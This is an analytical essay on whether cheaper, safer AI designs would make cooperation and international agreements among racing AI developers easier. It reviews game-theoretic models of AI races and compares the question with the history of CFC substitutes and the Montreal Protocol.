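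Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed a more general version of this problem while they worked at OpenAI. In their paper, companies cooperate by keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and they can still compete in everything else. They name five factors that make cooperation more likely, and a fall in the safety cost from 6 to 2 affects two of them directly:

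- High trust: each company is more confident that the other will cooperate.
- Shared upside: mutual cooperation is worth more. In the two-party model it rises from −6 to −2.
- Low exposure: a company loses less if it cooperates and its rival doesn't. Its result improves from −15 to −11.
- Low advantage: a company gains less by cheating on a cooperative rival. This stays at −1.
- Shared downside: mutual defection is worse for both. This stays at −10.

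OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper, says that cheaper and easier precautions would reduce the temptation to ignore them, but lists this under "low advantage". The label matters little, because the incentive depends on the difference between cheating and cooperating, which a cheaper design shrinks from 5 to 1. The summary also gives an example of a rule that led companies to adopt a safer alternative. Electronics manufacturers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell their products in the European Union, so they had little to fear there from a rival that kept using lead.

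Askell and colleagues also explain why the losses from taking precautions are hard to separate from the advantage of reaching the market first. The delay hurts a company more if the first to market wins most of the customers. But they point out that later entrants often do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Where that is true, a company loses less than it fears by waiting for a safer design.

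Trust doesn't matter in the two-party model, because a party gains the same amount by cheating whatever its rival does, but it can be decisive in other situations. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between two states that could race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the best humans at every cognitive task. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0.

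They then argue that two of these numbers are too high. They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race brings several separate risks of catastrophe, including war and loss of control over AI. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser, who might steal the winner's models or sabotage its data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

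However, if its rival holds back, a state still does as well by racing as by holding back (3 either way), and if its rival races, it does better by racing (1 rather than 0). A state with any doubt about its rival would therefore race, unless its own restraint made the rival more likely to hold back, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe it would.

A safer alternative could make mutual restraint more valuable. If it raised that value from 3 to 3.5, restraint would be the better choice for any state more than two-thirds confident that its rival would reciprocate. At exactly two-thirds, restraint (3.5 × 2/3) and racing (3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3) both yield about 2.33 on average. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers is meaningful, so the threshold only illustrates how even a modest improvement could matter once the advantage from racing has fallen.

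Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis simplifies a great deal. It treats each company as either cooperating or not, and assumes that companies can tell what their rivals are doing. It also models their interaction as a one-time game, which probably makes it too pessimistic, since companies that interact repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish cheating.

### What models of AI races find

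More detailed models of AI races mostly support the worry about competitive advantage. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models teams racing for a large prize. Taking precautions reduces a team's gains at every step, and the team moves at speed 1. A team that skips precautions avoids that loss and moves at a higher speed, s, but it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Over time, teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

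If skipping precautions makes a team s times as fast, the teams' individual and collective interests conflict only when the chance of disaster is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, this range is about 33% to 78%. At higher risks, the teams end up choosing safety without any rule. At lower risks, they earn more as a group by skipping precautions, so Han and colleagues think regulators shouldn't punish them for it.

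Cheaper precautions would hardly change the limits of this range, because the prize is so much larger than their cost. In the numerical example, the prize is worth 100 per step and precautions cost 1. Precautions that slow a team down less wouldn't end the conflict either. Even if a careless team is only 1% faster, the range still runs from about 1% to 67%, because the faster team takes the whole prize however small its lead. As with the trading firms, the advantage stays large as the performance gap closes.

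Han and colleagues propose letting teams voluntarily promise each other to take precautions, with sanctions that slow down any team that breaks its promise. In the model, these commitments make teams safer in the range where their interests conflict, while teams that made no promise remain free to take risks. But the model assumes that a team can tell when its partner has cheated. It also assumes that a disaster harms only careless teams, so it is a poor guide to catastrophes that would harm everyone.

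#### Competition for the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studied companies that do share the harm. His model follows three AI companies from the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. When they race, this period takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

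Gan separates two reasons for the difference. The companies compete for a commercial prize, which is much like *a* in the two-party model, and each ignores the harm that falls on the others. Removing the competition first closes over 90% of the gap in the chance of catastrophe. Averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, competition accounts for 65% of the gap. These figures fall to 69% and 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

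In this model, safety work alone isn't enough. If every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety, five times the baseline share, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. If one company holds back on its own, that also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly slow down. Gan finds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

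These figures follow from Gan's assumptions and don't estimate real risks. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and he set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. He therefore assumed that companies race hard and worked out how much competition would explain this. The calculation shows that competition could outweigh the other motives, but it isn't independent evidence that competition does outweigh them.

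Gan also describes a way to reduce the advantage without improving the safer design. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals.

#### Racing and restraint as self-fulfilling expectations

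Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* whether two companies could restrain themselves without government intervention. In their model, each company's profits grow as its own AI improves and shrink as its rival's AI improves. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest speed at which the companies can develop AI. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

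If this risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, a pattern where both keep pace with safety research is stable, but one where both race forever is not. In between, both patterns are stable, and each company does what it expects its rival to do. In one example from this middle range, a company that slows down for a while against a rival that never does gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. The loss is under 2%, but that is enough to stop a company from slowing down alone, even though both would prefer to slow down together. An agreement might help here even with a weak penalty, because it could change what each company expects its rival to do.

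The model's nearest equivalent to a safer design is faster safety research, which lets companies make more progress before they run any risk. This makes mutual restraint possible in more situations. For example, suppose a company's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and the chance of disaster per unit of time is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. If safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, restraint is stable when this risk is at least 0.5. If it moves at nine-tenths of their top speed, the risk only has to be at least 0.1.

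But it doesn't always rule out racing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a risk that rises steadily as AI gets further ahead of safety research. In this case, racing can remain stable even when safety research moves almost as fast as the companies can.

Restraint also becomes harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. If safety research moves at half speed, a company that races in secret for a year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed development before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint may last only if this delay in responding is short enough. When the risk is high enough, restraint can last regardless of the delay.

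#### Parties in different positions

In a real race one party is usually ahead, but the two-party model treats both alike. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, models a frontrunner and a laggard. The boost a country gets from racing equals the safety it gives up divided by the uncertainty about how the technology will develop, so a country can expect to gain less from the same shortcut when the race is less predictable. If it gives up 0.15 of a maximum of 1, the boost is 0.3 when the uncertainty is 0.5, but only 0.15 when the uncertainty is 1.

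Experiments suggest that parties that fall behind are more likely to take risks. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies choose in each round between a safe step that costs money and an unsafe one that takes them 1.5 times as far but adds to the risk of a setback. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the leader at the end wins a prize. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development.

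Governments and company boards may behave differently from people playing a game in a laboratory. But if laggards in real races behave like those in the game, the average slowdown from a safer design could be a misleading guide to whether developers would agree to it. A leader might accept a design that slows everyone down because the leader would stay ahead, while a laggard would see accepting it as giving up the chance to catch up. An agreement would then have to offer the laggard something more, such as access to the safer design.

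### Where the penalty comes from

The two-party model assumed that someone could impose a penalty. Companies within one country can often rely on their government to impose one. Askell and colleagues compare two schemes that industries set up to regulate themselves: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care. They report that the nuclear scheme is generally thought more successful, perhaps because it can call on a government regulator that can impose sanctions.

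States have no government above them, so a treaty between them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each country must find it in its own interest to stay in. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to study such treaties. The first determines how many countries sign, what they agree to and how outsiders behave. In the second, countries interact indefinitely and must not be able to escape a threatened punishment by renegotiating. In both models, a treaty can do little to improve on what countries would do without it when many countries share the resource.

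Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, explains that agreements form only when cooperation costs countries little and brings them large benefits, and that in those cases the countries would have done much of what they agreed to anyway.

An example much cruder than Barrett's models shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 countries can each pay 2.5 to adopt a safer design, and each adoption reduces the expected harm to every country by 1. If all adopt it, each gains 97.5. But no country will adopt it alone, since it would pay 2.5 to gain 1.

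An agreement can hold among three of the 100 countries, but it won't grow beyond that. Each of the three pays 2.5 and gains 3. If one leaves, the other two will stop as well, because they would be paying 2.5 to gain 2. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it gains 3 for free outside the agreement, while inside it would gain 4 and pay 2.5, leaving it with 1.5.

Now suppose engineers reduce the cost to 1.5. Two countries can sustain an agreement alone, so the third can leave without causing it to collapse, and it gains by doing so. The cheaper design therefore shrinks the agreement from three countries to two. All the countries adopt the design only when the cost falls below 1, and then they don't need a treaty.

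This is a serious problem for the agreement argument, but a penalty for staying outside would solve it. A country that joins bears the cost of the design and gains an extra 1, so at a cost of 2.5 it will join if the penalty is at least 1.5. At a cost of 1.5, a penalty of 0.5 is enough. Lowering the design's cost therefore reduces the penalty needed, but may achieve very little without one.

How far Barrett's pessimism applies to AI depends partly on the number of parties. Only a few companies and countries build the most advanced systems, which should make an agreement easier than one among a hundred countries. That advantage will shrink if more companies and countries learn to build such systems. Gan finds that each company races harder as the number of companies grows, even if the total danger from a given effort stays the same.

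Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty has to make countries both join and comply. Trade restrictions might do both, but he warned that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommended breaking the problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

Negotiators on AI could try something similar, starting with uses for which a safer design already works well. Countries might agree to keep agents out of one kind of work where narrow tools work well enough, long before they could agree to give up agents in general. The weakness of this approach is that it would probably reach the most valuable uses last, and those are the uses where countries would gain most from cheating.

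Dugoua gives a more hopeful answer to Barrett's result. She argues that even a modest treaty, if it is binding, can lead companies to develop better substitutes, which make the next treaty cheaper to accept. If she is right, governments can start negotiating before a cheap alternative exists.

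## What happened with CFCs before and after the Montreal Protocol

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, American companies had been selling sprays without CFCs for about a decade. But nobody was selling a tested replacement for the CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners, and companies did most of the work of developing one after the treaty.

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Refrigerator makers adopted them from 1928 to replace poisonous or flammable fluids. CFCs were also cheap and very stable, so other manufacturers began using them to propel hairspray, blow bubbles into foam and clean circuit boards.

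### Why sprays were easy and refrigerators were hard

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. A single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules because the reactions do not use it up. A thinner ozone layer would let through more ultraviolet light, causing more skin cancer and cataracts. DuPont, the American company that dominated the market, pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile, it argued that restrictions would be unwarranted and expensive.

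Sprays were the easiest use to give up, since deodorant also comes as a roll-on and hairspray in a pump bottle. SC Johnson announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs as propellants, most of its American competitors followed, and the US government banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), written by people who took part in the phase-out, reports that the alternatives were so much cheaper that Mexico's spray makers led their own switch.

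However, this cheap alternative didn't lead to an international agreement. Canada and a few European countries also banned CFC sprays, but most of Europe went on using them. European spray makers denied that alternatives were available, even though European sprays sold in the United States no longer contained CFCs. DuPont and other US producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the American ban, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy. DuPont later supported the treaty partly because American officials could assure it that European producers would gain no advantage.

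CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators because a replacement has to evaporate and condense much as a CFC does, or the machine needs a new design. Chemists knew that the best candidates would resemble CFCs but contain less chlorine. For example, replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Some of these compounds appear in patents from the 1930s, but companies lacked a cheap way to make most of them in bulk, evidence that they weren't toxic, and equipment that worked with them.

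By the late 1970s, DuPont's scientists had identified several possible replacements, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and they stopped most of their research into them around 1981. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman later in the decade, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Regulation had also become less likely. Industry had blocked a proposal by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit other uses of CFCs, and the new Reagan administration was hostile to regulation. In 1982 and 1983, the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2% and 4%.

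Some public research did continue. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began working on alternative refrigerants in 1982. It measured the physical properties of candidate chemicals and put the results into software that helped companies predict how mixtures would behave. In *Economic Assessment of the NIST Alternative Refrigerants Research Program*, a study for NIST based on a survey of companies, Shedlick, Link and Scott (1998) estimated that the programme's benefits to industry were almost four times its cost. The programme is a modest example of useful preparation, though most of the benefit depended on the treaty, which gave companies a reason to buy the software.

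### From the ozone hole to a full ban

In March 1985, 34 countries agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but didn't limit CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica had been disappearing every spring since at least 1981. Scientists had expected a gradual decline, and the discovery of this "ozone hole" revived public concern before anyone had proved what caused it.

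In September 1986, DuPont changed its position and supported international limits on CFCs. Two of its scientists, Joseph Steed and Mac McFarland, had calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. Industry also conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years, which made it much harder to argue that a phase-out was impossible.

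According to Shedlick and colleagues, the 1987 treaty capped production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels by 1990 and required cuts to 80% of those levels by 1994 and 50% by 1999. (Dugoua dates the last step to 1998.) Environmental groups had asked for a complete phase-out within ten years, but diplomats failed to agree on one.

In March 1988, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and researchers confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic hole. DuPont called for a complete phase-out within days. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that Heckert had said only three weeks earlier that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. The company still had no replacement for the most important uses, and it warned that if none was ready in time, architects might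 have to redesign airtight buildings to let in breezes.

The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that alternatives for refrigeration and other key uses were at least five years away. DuPont was relying on a compound called 134a, which still had to pass health and environmental tests. Steed said it looked good but came with no guarantees, since a slight change in such a compound could make it far more toxic. The company had recently begun a two-year test of a promising solvent for cleaning electronics and found it highly toxic to laboratory animals before the test ended.

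Six months later, DuPont announced that it would start commercial production of 134a in Texas in 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone* called the compound HCFC-134a, but its proper name is HFC-134a because it contains no chlorine. Either the five-year estimate had been cautious or DuPont was now willing to build a factory before it had all the test results. Switching would still be a large change, because American equipment worth more than $135 billion depended on CFCs.

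Competing producers also jointly tested the leading candidates for toxicity. In December 1988, the Alternative Fluorocarbon Environmental Acceptability Study examined how 12 possible substitutes might affect people and the environment once they were in the air. It didn't cover whether they would work in industrial equipment.

Governments agreed in London in June 1990 that industrialised countries would end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. Developing countries had longer. Within a decade of the original treaty, production and consumption of CFCs had fallen by more than 80%.

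### Were the substitutes ready?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that the Montreal Protocol was largely in the interest of American manufacturers, which had already begun to move to safe alternatives. The New York Times wrote in 2002 that the treaty had succeeded largely because substitutes were readily available.

Whether they were right depends on the use:

| Use of CFCs | Alternatives in September 1987 | Work that remained |
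|---|---|---|
| Sprays | On sale in the United States for about a decade | Adopting them in Europe and elsewhere |
| Foam food packaging | HCFC-22, already in large-scale production | Regulatory approval, which came in the United States in 1988 |
| Cleaning electronics | New solvents in development | Toxicity tests, or a new way of making circuit boards |
| Refrigerators and car air conditioners | HFC-134a and others, known to chemists but not in commercial production | Toxicity tests, factories and new equipment |

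Companies could also reduce CFC use without substitutes by recycling the chemicals and fixing leaks. Car mechanics, for example, routinely let leftover coolant escape when they refilled an air conditioner because the coolant was too cheap to save. These measures and the alternatives to sprays could achieve much of the 50% cut, so Sunstein's account is partly right about the first treaty but wrong about a complete phase-out, which needed new refrigerants.

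Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought the treaty itself changed what industry could do. He wrote that it was "moving industry in directions that two years earlier had been considered impossible". As a participant, Benedick had reason to think well of the treaty, and he cited only press articles for this claim. But the policy scholar Edward Parson's history of the period supports him on an important point by describing how companies abandoned research on substitutes when regulation became unlikely.

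Price estimates also count against the view that better substitutes made the treaty possible. Around 1981, manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. In 1987, a panel of experts from five countries, working for the EPA, estimated that they would cost three to five times as much to produce. Maxwell and Briscoe give a higher projection, five to ten times, for replacements of the two most common CFCs. The estimates may not be strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that substitutes became cheaper between the failure to regulate in 1980 and the treaty of 1987. In the two-party model, the safety cost c hardly changed, while the ozone hole greatly increased the expected harm h.

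These prices also added little to the cost of products that contained only a small amount of CFCs. If a refrigerator contains half a kilogram of CFCs at $1.50 a kilogram, a substitute that costs five times as much adds only $3 to the cost of making it. Replacing or adapting machines cost more, but manufacturers could limit that expense by waiting until they introduced new models.

### How Dugoua measured the treaty's effect

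Dugoua tested whether research on substitutes increased because of the treaty. She compiled a list of 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She searched for their names, including 39 alternative names for HCFC-22, in about 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of the molecules.

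Research on chemicals might have increased in the late 1980s anyway, so she needed a comparison group. She used hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but no connection to the ozone layer. From this group she chose the 28 chemicals whose patent or article counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. She also used software that identifies the topics of documents to adjust for differences in what the patents and articles were about.

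Her main method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed:

effect of the treaty = change for the substitutes − change for the comparison chemicals

Dugoua estimated that the treaty led to about 21 extra patents a year for each substitute between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400% over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. This estimate subtracts the change in patents for comparison chemicals, so if patents per substitute had risen by 10 a year and patents per comparison chemical by 4, the effect would be 6. She estimated an increase of more than 500% for scientific articles. The effect became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles, which fits the time companies and scientists need to produce results worth publishing.

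But this method counts a patent three times if it names three substitutes, and about 40% of the patents name more than one. Dugoua therefore also treated all 14 molecules as a single group and counted each patent once. She compared the group with a weighted average of hazardous air pollutants whose patent and article counts up to 1985 closely matched those of the substitutes. This method, called a synthetic control, gave increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles, or 84 extra patents and 49 extra articles a year.

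The smaller figures are probably a better guide to how much research increased, because multiplying 21 extra patents by 14 molecules gives 294 a year but counts many patents more than once. Either way, the increase is large. When Dugoua repeated the synthetic-control calculation for the comparison chemicals, as if the treaty had affected them, she rarely found an effect as big.

The percentages are the same in Dugoua's 2021 working paper and in the version she completed in June 2023, three days before the Review of Economics and Statistics accepted the article. But her conclusion became more cautious. In 2021, she concluded that the treaty and the rules that followed it had triggered almost all of the science and innovation on CFC substitutes. The 2023 version omits this claim, and in the abstract of the published 2025 article, she claims only that the treaty increased such work.

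#### What else could explain the increase

Dugoua's estimates reflect everything after 1987 that affected CFC substitutes but not hazardous air pollutants. That includes the stricter agreements of 1990 and 1992, the national laws that put them into effect, and the scientific findings of March 1988, six months after the treaty. If a company began to look for substitutes because of those findings, its work would appear in her data as an effect of the treaty.

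She partly addresses this problem by looking at six substitutes with uses that consumers never see, such as cleaning precision parts. Patents on almost all of these also rose sharply, so consumer pressure probably wasn't the main cause. But the science could also have influenced companies by making stricter regulation more likely. An environmental manager at an electronics company told Maxwell and Briscoe that "the writing was on the wall" and that his firm preferred to move at its own pace.

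The estimates also don't show what would have happened if the United States had regulated CFCs on its own. Dugoua compares the treaty with a world in which countries took only limited action by themselves. In 1986, however, Steed and the head of an industry association believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted. American rules might therefore have led to some of the same research, though companies would have had less reason to invest if their foreign competitors could keep using CFCs.

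Patents on the 14 molecules also reflect only part of the change. Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 only about 15% of the applications that once used ozone-depleting substances had switched to fluorinated chemicals such as HFCs. The rest had moved to other technologies, stopped leaks or disappeared. Many electronics companies, for instance, replaced CFC solvents with water-based cleaning or found ways to make circuit boards that needed no cleaning. These companies didn't wait for the chemical industry's substitute, and few of their inventions would appear in Dugoua's count.

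#### Had companies hidden their discoveries?

The increase in patents could be misleading if companies had developed substitutes in secret and patented them only when the treaty made them valuable. In 1986, European producers did suspect that DuPont supported regulation because it had made a technical breakthrough.

Dugoua argues that such companies would have rushed to patent their discoveries as soon as governments signed the treaty. Several firms were working on the same molecules, so a rival could have filed first if they delayed. Patents would then have jumped suddenly in late 1987. She found a gradual rise instead, with similar trends among firms that had patented substitutes before and those that hadn't. Of the 566 companies that patented substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before, although the experienced companies still produced 57% of the patents.

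Parson adds that companies couldn't easily have finished the work in secret. To show that a solvent cleaned circuit boards properly, for example, a chemical company had to test it with the electronics manufacturers that would use it.

DuPont and its American competitor Allied probably did have a head start on some technologies, since in the weeks after the treaty they applied for several patents that later inventors cited often. Companies may also have had unpublished knowledge that they couldn't patent, such as which candidates had failed early tests. But a company with a finished refrigerant in reserve would have had little reason to tell the public in March 1988 that it needed at least five more years. Patents on HFC-134a also rose from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990, which suggests that most of the work was new.

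### Expected feasibility and a modest first step

Dugoua argues that negotiators could reasonably expect industry to comply even if substitutes weren't ready. The 1987 targets reflected what industry thought it could achieve with enough research, so the parties expected the treaty's costs to be low. Companies then had to do that research to meet the targets.

The 2021 version of Dugoua's paper uses a formula to show how one agreement makes the next one cheaper:

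new cost = old cost × (1 − r)^q

The cost is what countries pay to cut one more unit of pollution. In the formula, q is the amount they cut in the previous period, and r is a learning rate between 0 and 1. For example, if the cost starts at 10, r is 0.02 and a first treaty requires cuts of 20 units, the cost falls to 10 × 0.98^20, or about 6.7. If countries cut nothing in the first period, the cost stays at 10. If they would accept small cuts at a cost of 10 but a complete ban only at 7 or less, they can agree in the second negotiation to a ban they would have rejected in the first.

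Dugoua's answer to Barrett's pessimism about treaties depends on this fall in cost, and costs fall only if the first step is binding. If companies had expected governments to ignore the 50% cut, they would have had as little reason to invest as they had in 1981.

The CFC agreements fit this pattern, but they don't isolate the effect of learning. Between 1987 and 1990, companies made progress on substitutes, and scientists found that the danger was worse than they had thought. Either change could have made a full ban more attractive. Substitutes were probably not fully ready when governments agreed to the ban in June 1990, since DuPont had planned to start commercial production of HFC-134a only that year. Negotiators were again relying partly on expectations, though with better evidence for them.

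The history therefore supports a modest version of the claim that preparing alternatives in advance makes agreement easier. Research in the 1970s had given industry a list of plausible substitutes and rough estimates of their cost. This made the five-year forecast more believable, and DuPont's limited progress on substitutes was one of its reasons for supporting regulation. But the list and the estimates already existed in 1981, when research stopped, and they helped only after other events had made governments willing to act and companies willing to invest.

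### Trade, money, DuPont and the science

The treaty's trade restrictions are a strong rival explanation for its success. Members couldn't trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty, and they threatened to extend the ban to products made with CFCs but not containing them. A country that refused to join would have struggled to sell refrigerators to members. The restrictions also protected companies that gave up CFCs early against competitors in countries without rules. Economists including Barrett credit the restrictions with solving the enforcement problem, and others credit them with bringing almost every country into the treaty.

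Andersen and colleagues point out that the restrictions were effective from the start because nearly all the major producing countries had signed. Many of the factories that used CFCs in developing countries also belonged to multinational companies or exported goods to countries that had signed. The restrictions and the search for substitutes probably reinforced each other, because companies were more willing to invest in substitutes when they knew their rivals couldn't undercut them by using CFCs.

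Industrialised countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs, but consumption was growing quickly elsewhere, and developing countries objected to paying for a problem they hadn't caused. The London agreement of 1990 therefore created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of switching away from CFCs. If CFC-free equipment for a factory cost $200,000 more than conventional equipment, the fund could cover the difference. The fund helps explain why countries that used few CFCs joined and complied, but not why governments signed in 1987, when it didn't yet exist. Industrialised countries also promised to help developing countries obtain the new technology, though they rejected proposals to make companies license it.

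DuPont's commercial interests mattered as well. By the mid-1980s, it made little profit from the two most common CFCs because the industry had too many factories and large customers demanded discounts. The substitutes would be harder to make, so fewer companies could compete, and DuPont expected to charge higher prices. Nobody would pay these prices while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe use the phrase "the green and the greedy" to describe the resulting coalition of environmentalists and DuPont.

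According to this explanation, DuPont supported regulation partly because its substitutes were expensive and couldn't succeed without it. The extra cost of the safer products discouraged users but was revenue for DuPont. The common account is the opposite, that DuPont supported regulation because it had a cheap substitute.

DuPont's support had limits, though. In 1986, it wanted to cap production at existing levels and make the transition over 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. It favoured the treaty over stricter American rules that would have forced a faster change. DuPont officials denied that money affected the 1988 decision, and one told Congress that nobody had discussed its financial effects that week. But Maxwell and Briscoe believe the company had effectively made the decision in 1986, with the commercial benefits in mind, and that the new science only sped it up.

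Changes in the scientific findings best explain the timing. Regulation and research both slowed when scientists lowered their estimates of ozone loss in the early 1980s, then picked up again after the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985. The findings of March 1988 led DuPont to abandon its position within days. But governments did not need scientific certainty to sign the first treaty, because they signed it before researchers had settled what caused the hole.

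Luck may also have played a part, through two events that had nothing to do with progress on substitutes. Benedick recalls that the outcome was uncertain until the end. President Reagan unexpectedly overruled opponents of CFC limits in his own administration, and some people have suggested that he did so because he had twice had skin cancer removed. The presidency of the European Community also passed from Britain, the strongest opponent of limits, which left supporters of limits leading the negotiations.

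### The harm that the substitutes caused

HCFCs replaced CFCs in many uses, but they still contain chlorine and damage the ozone layer. Some do far less damage than others. HCFC-123, for example, has less than 2% of the ozone-depleting potential of CFC-12. Environmental groups soon proposed banning many HCFCs, and in 1990 the US Congress adopted limits that included an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute at the time.

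DuPont had planned to use HCFCs to meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs, and it objected strongly. It argued that even the possibility of regulation would discourage companies from investing in substitutes, so users would keep their CFCs for longer. The argument was self-interested, but the concern was reasonable, because a company is less likely to build a factory for a safer product if it expects the government to ban that product before the factory has paid for itself.

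The 1992 Copenhagen agreement dealt with this by allowing HCFCs as an interim measure. Industrialised countries would phase them out by 2030, much more slowly than CFCs, and were expected to move to HFCs. In 2007, the parties brought the HCFC phase-out forward, largely because many HCFCs also warm the climate.

HFCs contain no chlorine and do almost no damage to the ozone layer. People use them in refrigerators, air conditioners, fire protection systems and inhalers (Du Toit, 2023, *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*). But they are also greenhouse gases, and HFC-134a warms the climate much more than the same amount of carbon dioxide. Some car industry executives worried about this in the 1990s, while their companies were adopting HFC-134a for air conditioning.

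Replacing HFCs raised some of the same questions as replacing CFCs. C2ES (2015), an American climate policy organisation, recorded that delegates at a workshop that year asked whether several suppliers could provide enough of the alternatives at reasonable prices. IGSD (2014), a research institute in Washington, reported that developing countries were also concerned that patents on the newest alternatives would limit access or raise prices. The parties nevertheless agreed in Kigali in 2016 to phase down HFCs, 29 years after they first restricted the chemicals that HFCs replaced.

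## Where the comparison between CFCs and AI fails

People who want international limits on AI often cite the Montreal Protocol because it shows that almost every country can agree to give up a useful but dangerous technology. It may also suggest that countries agree more readily when a safer replacement is available, but this lesson is much harder to apply to AI.

### How writers on AI use the precedent

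Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an international laboratory that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. It would work on safer designs while its member states banned large training runs everywhere else. They cite as precedents the move from CFCs to "the safer HFC technology" and the move to unleaded petrol, which they say was less competitive than leaded petrol until governments restricted the leaded kind.

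In this proposal, the ban comes before the safer design. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that safer designs carry a safety tax and that competition favours unsafe systems. They also say that none of the safer designs they mention could compete with ordinary systems that use more computing power. Their version of the precedent therefore supports requiring a safer design first and expecting researchers to supply it afterwards. It gives less support to the agreement argument, in which the safer design comes first and makes governments more willing to sign.

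Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, name three conditions that helped the Protocol succeed: a clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives, and economic arrangements that made the deal acceptable to developing countries. Chemists could identify HFC-134a as an alternative in 1987, but nobody was selling it. Grey and Segerie warn that AI develops faster than the problems climate agreements address, involves more diverse actors, and affects competition more immediately.

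Other writers draw lessons that have little to do with substitutes. Josephine Schwab's *What AI governance can learn from climate* points to the measurable indicators that scientists gave policymakers and to the trade measures against countries that stayed out. Chatham House, a British policy institute, notes that a draft of the legal text for the 2016 agreement on HFCs was ready years before governments could agree on it. Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025) presents the treaty as a model for AI, but the episode's description wrongly states that all 198 parties signed in 1987. Many joined later, when trade restrictions and money gave them reasons to.

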